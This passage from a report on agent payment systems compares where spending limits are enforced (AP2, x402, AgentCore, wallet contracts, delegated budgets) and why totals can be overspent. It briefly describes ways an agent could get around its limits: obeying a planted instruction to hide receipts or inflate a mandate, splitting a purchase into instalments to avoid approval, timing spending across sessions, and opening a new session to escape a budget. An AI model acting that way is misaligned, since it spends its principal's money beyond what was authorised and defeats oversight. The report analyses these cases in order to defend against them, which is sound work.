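When the agent buys on its own, Layer 2 works like AP2's open mandates and Layer 3 like its closed ones. A thief who copied a Layer 3 document would have about five minutes to use it. A Layer 2 document with constraints can stay valid for a month, but it works only with the agent's private key.

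The network receives the payment half of Layer 3 and the merchant receives the cart half. *Quantifying Trust* (2026), a proposal for managing the financial risk of agents, lists what a checker must verify when the agent buys alone. The signatures and fingerprints must be valid, the credentials must not have expired, and the final values in Layer 3 must satisfy the Layer 2 constraints that the agent has disclosed. These checks cover one purchase, but the constraints can include budgets and recurrence, according to a draft on the document site of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Mastercard's overview does not name a company that must add up the purchases to enforce a budget.

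### Three orders on a $200 budget

Suppose the principal allows an agent to spend up to $100 per order and $200 a month on office supplies. The $100 limit fits AP2's amount range. The monthly budget is harder to express, because an AP2 budget has a maximum and a currency but no period, and it never resets. Setting the recurrence constraint to "monthly" would not help, because that setting requires a gap between payments and would block another order in the same month.

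The principal can instead sign a mandate that is valid only in October, with a $200 budget and recurrence set to "on demand", then sign another for November. Verifiable Intent would require a similar routine because a Layer 2 mandate lasts no more than about 30 days.

In October the agent places three orders:

| Order | Within the $100 ceiling? | Total so far | Decision by a checker that keeps the total |
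| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $80 | Yes | $80 | Approve |
| $90 | Yes | $170 | Approve |
| $60 | Yes | $230 | Refuse |

A checker with no record of the earlier orders would also approve the $60 one, bringing the total to $230, because the signatures are valid and $60 is below both the ceiling and the $200 budget. It would keep approving orders of up to $100 each until the mandate expired, so the budget would add no limit beyond the ceiling.

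A signed mandate cannot track spending by itself, because the principal signs it before the agent buys anything and it does not change after each order. The agent could present its receipts along with the mandate, but an agent controlled by a planted instruction could leave one out, and the signatures on the rest would show only that those receipts are genuine. Someone other than the agent therefore has to keep a record of what it has spent.

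### Who must keep the total

AP2's rule for a budget is simple arithmetic. If *B* is the budget, *S* the sum of the payments approved so far under the mandate and *a* the new payment, the checker approves only if

*S* + *a* ≤ *B*,

and then adds *a* to *S*. The rule requires somebody to track *S*, but it does not name one company to do it. The answer has to come from the general duty to check constraints. The credential provider must evaluate every constraint in the payment mandate, so it has to keep the total, and the network has to do the same where it takes part. A provider that keeps no total can't honestly approve the payment. Its proper response would seem to be the "unresolved_constraint" error, which AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows when a checker is unable to verify that a purchase meets the constraints.

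Under AP2, the agent should also store the receipt for each successful purchase and narrow its use of the open mandate accordingly. After the $80 order, it should treat the mandate as good for another $120. AP2 suggests that ordinary code guard the agent's private key and check each closed mandate before signing it. That code is well placed to track spending, since the agent can't buy anything under the open mandate without its signature. But the bank and the shop can't confirm that the code ran, and AP2 is meant to limit agents without anyone having to trust them.

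The specification also contradicts itself about using a mandate more than once. Under AP2, an agent must not present an open mandate again unless it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. This rule prevents an agent from using one mandate for two carts while both payments are pending. Read literally, it also blocks the $90 order after the $80 order succeeds, even though the recurrence constraint exists to permit such reuse. Elsewhere, AP2 states that a successful receipt "often" ends an open mandate's usefulness, which implies that some mandates remain usable after a successful payment. Developers will probably treat the recurrence constraint as an exception, but the specification should state this exception explicitly.

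Even a careful total can differ slightly from the money spent, because it adds up the amounts in closed mandates. If a hotel captures 15% more than the agent signed for, the total leaves out the extra. Stripe avoids this problem with its Shared Payment Tokens by counting captures. There is also no rule for refunds, so if the principal returns the $80 order, the mandate apparently still has only $120 left.

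AP2's sample programs show how the documents fit together. They use mock payment providers, so they aren't evidence of how well a real bank would keep a running total of spending.

### When each checker sees part of the spending

A mandate can allow more than one payment method. AP2's example list of allowed methods contains a card and an account on UPI, India's instant payment system. If different companies supply the two, each company is a credential provider with its own records.

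Suppose the agent pays for the $80 and $60 orders by card and the $90 order from the bank account. The card's provider counts $140 and the account's provider counts $90. Each correctly approves its payments because its own total is under the $200 budget, but the principal has spent $230. If *k* providers each enforce a budget of *B* without sharing their totals, the agent can spend up to *k* × *B*, which is $400 for two providers and a $200 budget.

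Payment receipts don't let one credential provider track spending through another, because AP2 has the processor send each receipt only to the agent, the credential provider for that payment and possibly the network. The receipt contains the fingerprint of the closed mandate but no field for the amount, so a company that received only receipts couldn't add up the spending. A card network could detect overspending if every payment ran over its cards and every provider passed on the mandates, but sharing a mandate with the network is optional, and a UPI payment wouldn't reach a card network at all. Each merchant sees only its own sales, and AP2 doesn't ask merchants to check the budget.

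The principal's simplest remedy is to allow only one card or account, so that one provider sees every payment. The principal can also divide the budget in advance, say into a $120 mandate for the card and an $80 mandate for the bank account. The agent then can't spend more than $200 in total, but it may be unable to use the full budget. The $90 order would fail at the bank account even if the agent had bought nothing else.

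A shared record avoids that waste. goodmeta, a small independent software project, offers a hosted service that checks a payment against a mandate and places a hold on the budget. The service then confirms the spending if the payment goes through, or releases the hold if it doesn't. The hold works like a card authorisation, except that it applies to the mandate rather than to a bank balance. The service limits total spending only if every provider consults it before paying.

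Companies that run the whole payment system can keep the total in one place. Dakota, whose platform sends payments in stablecoins, has its own form of mandate and checks every payment at a single point. In its documentation, Dakota warns customers not to confuse a shared cap with a cap for each payee. Three payees who share a monthly cap of $10,000 can receive $10,000 a month between them, but they can receive $30,000 if the cap applies to each payee. Dakota calls this confusion the most common way for a mandate to authorise more than its owner intended, though it gives no figures.

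Software can query Dakota for the amount left in a budget, but Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget (BETA)* calls the result advisory, because another payment may use the money first. If two agents each see $60 left and each try to spend it, the gate should approve only one. When a stored amount is unreadable and Dakota can't calculate the total, the gate denies the payment, which will occasionally stop a legitimate purchase.

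### What a signature proves

A valid chain of signatures shows that the principal agreed to the constraints and that the agent named in the mandate made the purchase. The strength of the evidence for the principal's agreement depends on whose key signed. AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, the user signs with a credential from an outside issuer, such as a bank. In the other, the company that provides the agent obtains the user's consent and signs with its own key. The signature then proves only that the company vouches for the user's consent. That may be good enough for a large company that a bank already knows, but it is weaker evidence in a dispute between the user and that company.

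The agent also drafts the mandate that the principal signs. An agent that has read a planted instruction could propose a $900 ceiling for a $139 purchase, and a principal who confirms without reading would give it a valid signature. Displaying the mandate on a screen the agent doesn't control makes this harder, because the agent can't show one figure and obtain a signature for another.

The signature also does not show that the purchase was sensible. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling disputes over agents' purchases, describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to buy a replacement laptop charger. The user's Verifiable Intent mandate lists approved merchants and a ceiling of $60. The agent buys a charger from an approved merchant for less than $60 and reports that it matches the request. Every signature is valid and every payment constraint is met, but the product specification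 shows that it is the wrong charger.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent by design allows an agent to buy the wrong charger, because software enforces the amount, payee and merchant but treats the product's name, brand, colour and size only as information. AP2 is stricter, because the shop must refuse a charger that isn't on AP2's list of product identifiers. That check wouldn't catch the mistake if the agent had listed the wrong charger and the principal hadn't noticed.

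AP2 claims only that its constraints limit the worst case when an agent chooses badly. This seems right for a single order, but over a month of orders, the budget caps total spending only if a checker keeps a running total.

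## How are limits set in stablecoin wallets and machine-to-machine payments?

An agent might make 50 payments of ten cents each for price histories, paywalled reviews and searches before making a single $139 payment for headphones. Many companies sell such things through an API, an interface for other software, and charge for each request. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, lists market data, temporary storage and the use of other AI models among agents' likely purchases.

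AWS's *Technical deep dive* (2026) gives 30 cents per payment as a typical fixed card fee. At that rate, the agent would pay $15 in fees for $5 worth of data. The developer could instead open an account with each supplier, but that takes work even for suppliers the agent uses only once. Stablecoin payments avoid both problems, but something other than a card issuer has to enforce the spending limit.

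### A ten-cent payment through x402

The x402 protocol takes its name from code 402, "Payment Required", in HTTP, the language that web browsers and servers use. Coinbase developed it and contributed it to the x402 Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched on 14 July with 40 members. Coinbase's *How x402 works* describes an exchange between a buyer, a seller's server and a facilitator, a company that checks and settles payments for the seller. If the agent buys a price history for ten cents, the exchange goes like this:

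1. The agent requests the price history.
2. The server replies that payment is required, and gives the price, the address to pay and the payment options it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment of ten cents, and the agent repeats its request with the signed payment attached.
4. The server asks the facilitator to check the payment.
5. The server looks up the prices.
6. The server asks the facilitator to settle the payment.
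7. The server delivers the price history and confirms the payment.

The developer guide of the blockchain Base puts the whole exchange at "seconds", without measurements.

The signature in step 3 is stricter than a card authorisation, where the merchant can sometimes capture more than the issuer approved. In Circle's guide, the signed message for USDC, Circle's dollar stablecoin, contains the payer, the payee, the amount, the period when the payment is valid and a single-use number. The seller therefore can't collect more than the signed amount, collect twice or collect after the deadline.

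But the signature doesn't reserve any money, so an agent with 50 cents in its wallet could sign ten of these payments within a minute. All ten signatures would be valid, but only five payments could settle, and the other sellers might already have done the work by then.

The buyer takes a risk too, because the money moves before the data arrives, and x402 has no equivalent of a chargeback. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, points out that a settled payment proves that the seller got the money but not that the buyer got the service. A low spending limit at least keeps the buyer's loss small if the service never arrives.

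Some sellers can't state a price in advance, for example when they charge by the length of an AI model's answer. x402 therefore also lets the buyer authorise a maximum and the seller collect only for what the buyer used. If an agent authorises 50 cents and uses 12, its budget needs to set aside the full 50 until the seller settles. Otherwise, several open authorisations could together exceed the budget.

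### A session with a budget and a lifetime

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is a service that developers can connect to their agents to let them pay through x402. AWS opened a preview in May 2026 and has since made the service generally available, according to The Paypers' *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*. When a seller requests payment, AWS checks the agent's budget, has the payment signed through a wallet from Coinbase or Stripe's Privy, and returns proof for the agent to send to the seller, according to AWS's *Process a payment*.

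Each payment belongs to a session. The example session in AWS's *Create a payment session* has a $100 budget and lasts 60 minutes, and AWS refuses further payments once the agent reaches either limit. AWS's *CreatePaymentSession* requires a session lifetime of 15 minutes to eight hours but makes the budget optional. Without a budget, the agent can keep paying until the session ends, the wallet is empty or some other control stops it.

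AWS deducts a payment from the budget before the wallet signs it, and restores the amount if the signing fails, according to AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*. With a $1 budget, ten payments of ten cents should go through and the eleventh should fail. Deducting first should also avoid the delay that can let simultaneous payments exceed the budget on a Stripe card, though AWS gives no test results. AWS mentions restoring money only after a failed signing, so a signed payment that the seller never collects probably still uses up budget.

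A developer can set a total budget for a session but no separate limit on each transaction. By default, AWS's plugin for one popular agent framework pays automatically whenever a website requests payment, so a $100 budget would allow a $90 charge for a page that normally costs ten cents. The developer can guard against this by keeping the budget small, which AWS recommends at first. They can also send paid requests through AWS's Gateway, where separate rules control which agents may use which services and with what parameters.

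The budget also resets with each session. An agent that runs all day needs at least three sessions, so a $100 budget per session permits $300 a day or more. Whoever opens the sessions therefore controls the total. AWS's *IAM roles for AgentCore payments* assigns opening sessions and making payments to separate roles, neither of which can do both. AWS warns developers not to combine the roles, since an agent with both could escape its limit by opening a new session with a larger budget. AWS lists no permission for editing an existing session, so even a legitimate increase seems to require a new one.

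AWS also offers a command-line option that automatically creates or reuses a session with a default limit. This saves developers some work, but they should check that it doesn't open a new session when the old one reaches its limit.

### Limits closer to the agent and closer to the money

AgentCore enforces its budget in Amazon's systems, outside the agent's own program. A developer can also add a limit inside the program. If they switch off automatic payment, their own code can refuse any price above, for example, 25 cents, or ask a person to decide. The code can also use information that a payment company never sees, such as whether the agent bought the same price history an hour ago. But the program may skip the check if it has a bug or an attacker takes it over.

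A limit enforced by the wallet provider is harder to get around than a session budget in AWS's AgentCore, because the provider controls the signing. A wallet policy is a rule that the provider checks before it signs, for instance that a transfer must be under $1 and go to an approved address. An AgentCore session budget counts only the payments in that session, so it leaves out anything a second application spends from the same wallet. A wallet policy can cover both applications if both need the provider's signature.

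With AgentCore, the person whose money the agent spends also has some control through the wallet. The user adds money on the wallet provider's own site, which the agent can't reach, and must separately give the agent permission to spend it through Coinbase's Spend Permissions or Privy's Delegated Actions. The user can later cancel the permission or withdraw the money. If the user adds only $20, the agent can't spend more than that, even if the developer has opened a session with a $100 budget.

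A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can enforce a limit without relying on the agent's software or a wallet company. The simplest version is a token allowance. The wallet's owner records in the stablecoin's contract that the agent's address may take up to $20. The contract subtracts each transfer from the allowance, so once the agent has spent $19.95, a ten-cent transfer fails.

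An ordinary allowance never resets. Coinbase's Spend Permissions add a period, so a named spender can take up to, say, $20 a day, and the contract checks the day's total before releasing any money. A session key, which is a temporary key that the owner's wallet contract accepts only for certain payments, allows more kinds of limits. Zhang and colleagues describe wallet contracts that can check how often an agent pays and how much it has spent in total before allowing a transfer. A thief who copies a session key can take only what remains under those limits, rather than everything the wallet's main key controls.

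In x402, a contract refuses an over-limit transfer at settlement, after the server has done the work. The seller may go unpaid unless the facilitator tests for the limit during its earlier check. A session budget or wallet policy takes effect before the payment is signed, so the seller never receives a payment that breaks it.

| Where the limit sits | Who can change it | If the agent's software fails | Delay and fees |
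| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own program | Anyone who can edit the program | The limit may fail too | Almost none |
| An AgentCore session | The developer, by opening another session | The limit holds unless the agent can open sessions | A check by AWS before signing, plus any wallet charges |
| The wallet provider's policy | Whoever administers the wallet | The limit holds unless the agent has administrator access | A check before signing, plus any wallet charges |
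| A smart contract | Whoever holds the owner's key | The limit holds unless the agent has that key or the contract has a flaw | A blockchain transaction to set or change the limit, and extra computation for each transfer |

Good figures on the cost of each option are scarce. AWS passes on Coinbase's charges for wallet use in its monthly bill. Ling and colleagues estimate blockchain fees at about a quarter of a cent per x402 payment, though the facilitator often covers them. That is a small fee on a ten-cent purchase. A contract that performs extra checks will cost somewhat more, and a change to its limit takes effect only after the blockchain has recorded it.

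A principal who can set a limit in only one place should probably set it in the wallet or the contract, at the most they can afford to lose. The agent's own program is better suited to a tighter limit that depends on the task, because if that limit fails, the wallet or contract limit still caps the loss.

### Settling many small payments together

The blockchain fee, at a quarter of a cent per payment, would be more than twice the price of a call that costs a tenth of a cent. Mastercard expects agents to make payments of fractions of a cent, and several systems therefore let them make many payments before any money moves. The buyer must commit something in the meantime, or the seller would be extending credit to unknown software.

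Circle's Nanopayments use signed payments like those in x402. Circle collects the signatures, calculates the net amount each party owes and settles it on the blockchain, with one network fee for the whole batch. Suppose one agent buys 1,000 calls from another at a fifth of a cent each, and the second buys 300 calls from the first at the same price. The first owes $2 and the second owes 60 cents, so a single transfer of $1.40 settles all 1,300 payments. The buyer commits to each payment when it signs, before settlement.

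The Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo wrote together, covers similar purchases. AgentCore now supports it alongside x402. Zhang and colleagues report that, like x402, it makes payment part of the request and gives access when the payment succeeds. They also list Tempo among the systems in which buyer and seller exchange signed updates and settle on the blockchain later.

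The usual way to secure such updates is a payment channel, and the protocol's sessions on Tempo follow this pattern. Suppose an agent expects to make a few thousand calls at a tenth of a cent:

1. The agent locks $5 in a smart contract for one seller.
2. After each call, it signs a voucher for the running total: 0.1 cents, then 0.2 cents, and so on.
3. After 2,000 calls, the latest voucher is for $2. The seller submits that one voucher to the contract.
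4. The contract pays the seller $2 and returns $3 to the agent's wallet.

The deposit is a hard cap on what the agent can spend with that seller, because the contract can't pay out more than it holds. The seller can check each voucher instantly and knows that the money is there. But the money stays locked up, so an agent that opens $5 channels with 20 sellers must deposit $100, even if it only spends $8.

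Mastercard Agent Pay for Machines, which launched in June 2026, seems to rely on Mastercard's promise to pay. *Agent Pay for Machines* describes a coffee shop that uses an agent to build its website. The agent finds suppliers of photographs, text, a domain name and hosting, and estimates the cost. The owner approves the plan with a spending limit backed by a card, a stablecoin wallet or a line of credit, and a smart contract records the approval. The agent then pays the suppliers with vouchers that stay off the blockchain. The suppliers submit their vouchers together and receive ordinary money or stablecoins.

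The owner commits to a limit before settlement. Mastercard guarantees settlement, so a supplier can accept a voucher without waiting for the money or trusting the agent. Mastercard doesn't specify whether it also locks the owner's money in advance.

It matters who adds up the vouchers because two vouchers could each be within the coffee shop's limit but together exceed it, as with simultaneous card payments. A payment channel avoids this by setting aside separate money for each seller. Mastercard promises that software will enforce the limits but doesn't explain where it keeps the total. Its guarantee gives it a strong reason to keep an accurate total, since somebody has to cover any excess.

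### When every payment is valid but the total is wrong

Zhang and colleagues conclude that an agent can depart from what its principal intended even if every payment it makes is valid. They name three ways this can happen, which would look something like this in AgentCore or a similar system:

- Repetition: the agent gets stuck and buys the same ten-cent price history 900 times, spending $90 of a $100 budget.
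- Splitting: the principal wants to approve any purchase above $1, so the agent pays for a $5 report in five instalments of $1.
- Timing: the agent spends $100 just before a session ends and another $100 just after the next one begins.

The survey bases its argument on how the systems work and doesn't measure how often agents do any of this. Zhang and colleagues also overstate one point when they write that authorisation rules don't capture cumulative spending. Their own classification includes wallet contracts that do, and AgentCore adds up the spending in each session. A running total would eventually stop the agent that splits its purchases, and a total carried over between sessions would stop the one that exploits the timing.

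Repeated purchases within the budget are harder to prevent, because the total is acceptable and only the purpose is wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems should take into account how often an agent pays and whom it pays, and tighten its limits when its behaviour changes. They also propose a single record that follows each purchase from the original request to the delivery of the service, so that a later check could detect 900 payments for one useful answer. For a problem this simple, a few lines in the agent's own program would also work. They could save the price history and refuse to buy it again, although the fault that caused the loop might also break this check.

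### Which wallets can also receive money

A stablecoin wallet can generally both send and receive money, because anyone who knows its address can send it tokens. Coinbase states that sellers can receive x402 payments at any address they control, including wallets that Coinbase holds for them, and that buyers can pay from Coinbase's developer wallets. The Coinbase and Privy wallets behind AgentCore must also be able to receive money, since users fund them by sending it. Circle's system supports both directions, since it nets incoming payments against outgoing ones.

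An AgentCore session, a token allowance and a session key are permissions to spend. They let an agent draw on a wallet but, unlike the wallet, can't hold or receive money. In Agent Pay for Machines, the coffee shop's agent has permission to pay, and the suppliers receive the payouts. But Mastercard expects agents to sell services to one another, so the same business could both make and receive payments.

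If an agent with a $100 session budget sells data and receives $500 in the same wallet, AWS still stops its payments at $100, but the wallet's balance can keep growing.

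## How can several agents share one budget without overspending it?

Suppose a coordinating agent has $100 to spend on a market report and uses five helper agents, each of which buys data on a different country. The coordinator gives each helper a credential to spend up to $30. Every credential is valid, since $30 is less than $100, but together they allow the helpers to spend $150.

The coordinator could instead split the budget and subtract each share from its own $100 as it hands it out. With $20 each, the helpers can't spend more than $100 between them. But the coordinator has to choose the shares before it knows what the data will cost:

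| Helper | Cost of the data | Share | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $5 | $20 | Finishes with $15 left over |
| B, C and D | $20 each | $20 each | Finish with nothing left over |
| E | $30 | $20 | Stops $10 short |

The whole job would have cost $95, which is within the budget, but it fails because helper E can't use the $15 that helper A doesn't need.

### Ceilings without a common total

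*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes the Agent Identity Protocol, which lets an agent pass on part of its authority in a signed token. Each agent that delegates work adds a signed block to the token, naming the helper and what it may do. A block can narrow the authority in the previous block but never widen it. In the paper's example, a person authorises a coordinating agent to spend up to $5, and the coordinator passes on $1 of that to a research agent. A service that receives the token checks the chain of signatures in under a millisecond, without contacting a central authorisation server.

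The budget in such a token is a ceiling for that token, not a running balance. The coordinator could sign $1 blocks for six helpers, and all six would be valid because $1 is less than $5. The helpers could even spend more than $6 in total, because the service doesn't add up what a helper has already spent, and a helper could use the same token again elsewhere. A helper can record its actual costs in the token when it finishes, but this record is optional and by default only the helper vouches for it. Prakash leaves control of total spending to the software that runs the agents.

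Prakash tested the protocol with 600 attacks, such as forged tokens and attempts to use a tool that the coordinator hadn't delegated. The protocol rejected all of them, as well as 100 attempts to widen a token's authority, some by raising its budget. None of these tests checked the sum of several valid budgets.

The helpers' individual limits can safely add up to more than the shared budget if another system enforces the total. With Stripe, for example, a business could give each helper's card a $30 budget and set a $100 limit on the cardholder. Helper E could then spend its $30 and helper A its $5, and the report would get finished for $95. But Stripe's total takes time to update, so five helpers working in parallel may well pay before it does.

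### Subtracting each share

A budget that passes from agent to agent stays intact if every agent obeys a conservation rule. Let *B* be the agent's original budget, *S* what it has spent itself, *R* what it has reserved for payments in progress, and *D* what it has delegated to helpers and not got back. The rule is

*S* + *R* + *D* ≤ *B*.

Five credentials of $30 break the rule, because their limits total $150 (*D*) and the budget is $100 (*B*). Five credentials of $20 satisfy it, but they take up the whole budget, so the coordinator can't spend anything itself until a helper returns some money.

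If each helper applies the same rule to its own share, the helpers together can't spend more than *D*, so the whole group can't spend more than *S* + *D*, which is at most *B*. This holds however many levels of helpers there are, so a helper can divide its $20 among helpers of its own.

The Python library Concordat (Sikaroudi, 2026) splits budgets this way. A budget can limit dollars, tool calls, and tokens, here meaning the fragments of text by which model providers charge. When an agent hands work to a helper, Concordat subtracts the helper's allowance from the parent agent's budget. If the parent's use of something is limited, the helper's must be too.

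Concordat counts text tokens and tool calls itself, but it has no price data, so the developer's application has to report every dollar spent. If the application fails to report a payment, the remaining dollar budget will be too high. An early version also accepted negative amounts, so a parent agent with $100 could have given a helper minus $50 and ended up with $150. Sikaroudi fixed this in the next version, but the bug shows that the subtraction needs checking as carefully as the limit.

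Sikaroudi's experiments test whether Concordat can stop a customer-service agent from changing an airline booking before the customer says yes, but they don't test the budgets. With the model GPT-4.1 and customers who pushed back, a standard agent made such changes in 13 of 50 tasks and the Concordat agent in none.

The Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol (AESP) keeps a record for the parent and each helper. It reserves a helper's limits out of the parent's remaining budget and also debits the parent for every payment the helper makes (Wang, 2026). In the example, the first three helpers could each have a $30 limit. The coordinator would then have $10 left, so AESP would reject a $30 limit for the fourth.

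Presumably each debit uses up part of the reservation, since otherwise a helper that spent its full $30 would take $60 from the parent's budget. The debit seems most useful when helpers are temporary. If a helper spends $30 and then shuts down, the parent's record still shows the $30, so the coordinator can't give the same money to a replacement.

AESP guarantees the total only under conditions that a developer could easily miss:

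- Every signature has to pass through AESP's policy engine, the software that checks payments against the limits. Wang states that the guarantee is void if an agent can reach the signing software directly.
- The agent must not be able to write to the files that hold the budget totals.
- Each limit applies to one asset on one blockchain, and AESP doesn't convert between them. An agent with a $100 limit in one stablecoin and a $100 limit in another can spend $200.

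A person also has to sign the certificate and policy of each new helper. This prevents a compromised coordinator from creating helpers with budgets of their own, but the signing would be tiresome if the coordinator started five new helpers for every report. Wang has published the software, with 208 automated tests, and proposes experiments to measure how many unauthorised payments it blocks.

### What happens when helpers pay at the same time

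Agents can overspend a shared budget even when each one checks it before paying. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) demonstrated this with three agents that each made one call to Claude Haiku 4.5. The spending was on model usage, not card purchases.

The three helpers shared a cap of 0.060 cents, and each call cost 0.023 cents. In the unsafe version, a helper checked the shared counter, called the model, and added the cost to the counter once the answer arrived. In each of the 30 runs, all three helpers checked before any of them had recorded a cost, so they all found the full budget available and together spent 0.069 cents.

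Khan compared this with three disciplined designs, one of them at two different caps. The first two use a lock, which makes the other helpers wait while one of them checks the budget and reserves money in a single step. The third splits the budget in advance. Khan's software reserved 31 for each call, to be safe:

| Design | Cap | Helpers that could proceed | Total spent | Runs over the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
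| Shared counter, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock, in Python | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared budget with a lock, in Rust | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Split budget, in Rust | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Split budget, in Rust | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

(The locked Rust version used a much shorter prompt, which is why it spent only 1.)

With a cap of 60, the designs that prevented overspending left work unfinished. The cap could cover two calls at 23 each, but the locked versions allowed only one, because each call had to reserve 31 and two reservations would total 62. The split gave each of the three helpers 20, less than the 31 it needed to reserve, so none could start. With a cap of 100, each share rose to 33 and all three helpers finished.

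The 30 runs were nearly identical because Khan set the model to give the same answer each time. They show how the fault works but not how often it would occur in real use. The unsafe version overspends only when the three calls together cost more than the cap. With a cap of 100, it would have spent 69 and appeared to work correctly, so a developer who tests with a generous budget could easily miss the fault.

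The lock is an old and simple remedy. AESP does the equivalent by checking the budget and reserving the amount before it handles any other request. Khan wrote a package for the programming language Rust that makes the compiler reject any program that copies a budget or uses it again after splitting it. For a single agent, Khan found that a four-line Python counter worked just as well. A careful programmer can also get the same result with a lock, so the package's benefit is that it protects programmers who forget to use one. It can't offer that protection in Python, the language of most of the frameworks that Khan studied.

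It also matters whether the software checks the budget before or after spending. Khan tested five existing mechanisms on a single agent that kept retrying a task, with a cap of two cents. All five went over the cap in all 30 runs. Three limited the number of steps, not the cost. The other two tracked the cost, but only after each call finished, so they always let through the call that exceeded the cap. Khan's package blocked that call in advance and never went over the cap.

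### The cost of reserving too much

To refuse a call in advance, the software has to estimate its price, because the actual price isn't known until the model finishes its answer. Khan's default estimator therefore reserves 4 to 6 times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the average was 6.2 times and the median was 2.5, so it reserved very large amounts for some calls.

If the software reserves five times what a call actually costs, a $2 call ties up $10 while it runs. Helpers sharing a $100 budget could make ten such calls at once, but an eleventh would have to wait, even though the ten will cost only $20. The software returns the excess when each call finishes. Splitting the budget makes this worse, because each helper needs room for the full reservation within its own share.

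Khan reduced the median reservation to 2.1 times the true cost with an estimator that adapts to earlier calls. A method that counts the text tokens exactly reserved almost the true cost, but it added about one to two seconds to each call. None of the estimators gives a reliable cap for models that reason before they answer, because providers also charge for hidden reasoning, which the usual limit on answer length doesn't cover.

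Ordinary purchases have this problem far less. A shop states its price in advance, so the agent can reserve that amount, plus a margin if the seller may capture extra. Large reservations are mainly a problem with services that charge by use, including those an agent pays through x402 by authorising a maximum.

If the reservations are reasonable, a common pool wastes less than fixed shares. Khan tried a five-cent pool with four helpers in Rig, a Rust framework for agents. The helpers spent four cents, but the pool was first come, first served, so they got 11, 6, 4 and 2 calls. Fixed shares would have been fairer to the last helper but might have left money idle with the others. A pool with a ceiling for each helper, as in the $30 cards under a $100 limit, is probably best for most groups of agents whose software can always reach the pool.

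### A catalogue of 63 overruns

Khan also catalogued 63 confirmed cases of agents running up unexpected bills between 2023 and April 2026. The cases come from 21 agent frameworks, and each includes a quoted report from GitHub, the site where developers share code and report faults. All the bills were for model use rather than card purchases, so they provide little evidence about whether agents overspend in shops.

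One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150, which accounts for most of the money recorded in the catalogue. Another user lost $235 in four days to a loop in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The catalogue can't show how often overruns happen. Khan chose popular projects that offered a budget setting or had a report of runaway costs, then searched them for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". A project without overruns had little chance of being included, so Khan doesn't estimate frequency. A second sample avoided the keywords by taking 20 projects in order of popularity, and 12 of them had at least one relevant report. But only one person classified those reports, often from the title and first comment, and the result is a share of projects, so it doesn't measure what share of agents' runs went over budget.

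Another 47 entries describe missing budget features without a confirmed overrun, which brings the catalogue to 110. Khan sorted all 110 by cause:

| Cause | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| The agent kept retrying | 27 |
| Costs were missing or hard to see | 22 |
| The text sent to the model kept growing | 13 |
| Stored data multiplied the cost | 13 |
| The framework had no working budget | 12 |
| Several helpers drew on one budget | 11 |
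| The framework silently dropped settings meant for the provider | 6 |
| Images or other media inflated the cost | 6 |

Khan's catalogue attributes 27 entries to retries and 11 to sound checks that fail when helpers run at the same time, although Khan calls the latter the most common failure. The categories are also rough. A second person who sorted the entries independently agreed with Khan only moderately about the causes (0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but much more closely about whether an entry was a confirmed fault or just a feature request (0.84). The catalogue is good evidence that several independent projects have had trouble with shared budgets, but retries and poor cost records seem to deserve at least as much attention.

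### When nobody knows whether a payment went through

Khan's package works within one running program. Helpers often run on separate computers, where a message can get lost or a program can crash halfway through a payment. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show how this can break a budget that the coordinator has split correctly. In dollars, their example looks like this:

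1. The coordinator has $40 and gives $20 each to helpers A and B.
2. B spends its $20.
3. A sends a $20 payment, but the reply gets lost.
4. The coordinator waits, assumes that A has failed, and takes back A's $20.
5. The coordinator gives that $20 to B, which spends it.
6. A's original payment goes through after all.

The helpers have now spent $60 from a $40 budget, although the coordinator's records balanced at every step until the last. A longer wait in step 4 wouldn't solve the problem, because however long the coordinator waits, it can't distinguish a failed payment from one whose confirmation is late.

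Zhu and Wang propose keeping the money reserved while the outcome is unknown. Before a payment leaves, the helper's software saves a record of the most the seller could charge and moves that amount into quarantine. The money can leave quarantine in three ways. If a genuine receipt arrives, the software counts the amount charged as spent and returns any remainder to the budget. If the payment gateway proves that it never accepted the payment and never will, the whole amount returns to the budget. If nobody can establish what happened, the money can be written off, and no agent may use it again.

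This turns the conservation rule into an exact account of where all the money is:

available + in transit between agents + reserved + quarantined + spent + written off = original budget.

In the example, A's $20 would have stayed in quarantine after step 3, so B couldn't have made its second purchase and the total would have stopped at $40. If A's payment had really failed but the gateway couldn't prove it, the principal would have lost the use of $20. Zhu and Wang accept this loss for the sake of safety, and they record it separately so the principal can see it.

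Unique payment numbers would not have helped here, because they only detect a repeated request, and A and B made two different requests to spend the same $20.

The protocol also covers cases where one agent receives work from several others. Suppose two helpers each pass a reviewer a result and a claim on the same unspent $10. If the reviewer added the claims, it would have $20 to spend. Zhu and Wang therefore trace each amount back to the original budget and let an agent combine only amounts that don't overlap.

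They also prove that no design can leave two helpers free to spend the same unassigned $20 if they lose contact with each other and with the coordinator, because neither can find out whether the other has spent it. Helpers that have to keep working through a network failure therefore need separate shares in advance, despite the waste. They can't move money between those shares until the connection returns.

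Zhu and Wang checked the design with software that explores the possible orders of events in small cases, and with two programs that they deliberately crashed. The design stayed within budget in every case they tried, and the checks caught a deliberately faulty version that refunded money after a timeout. They didn't test it with live payments. Their proof assumes that agents can pay only through a gateway that enforces the rules, and that the gateway can reliably report what it accepted.

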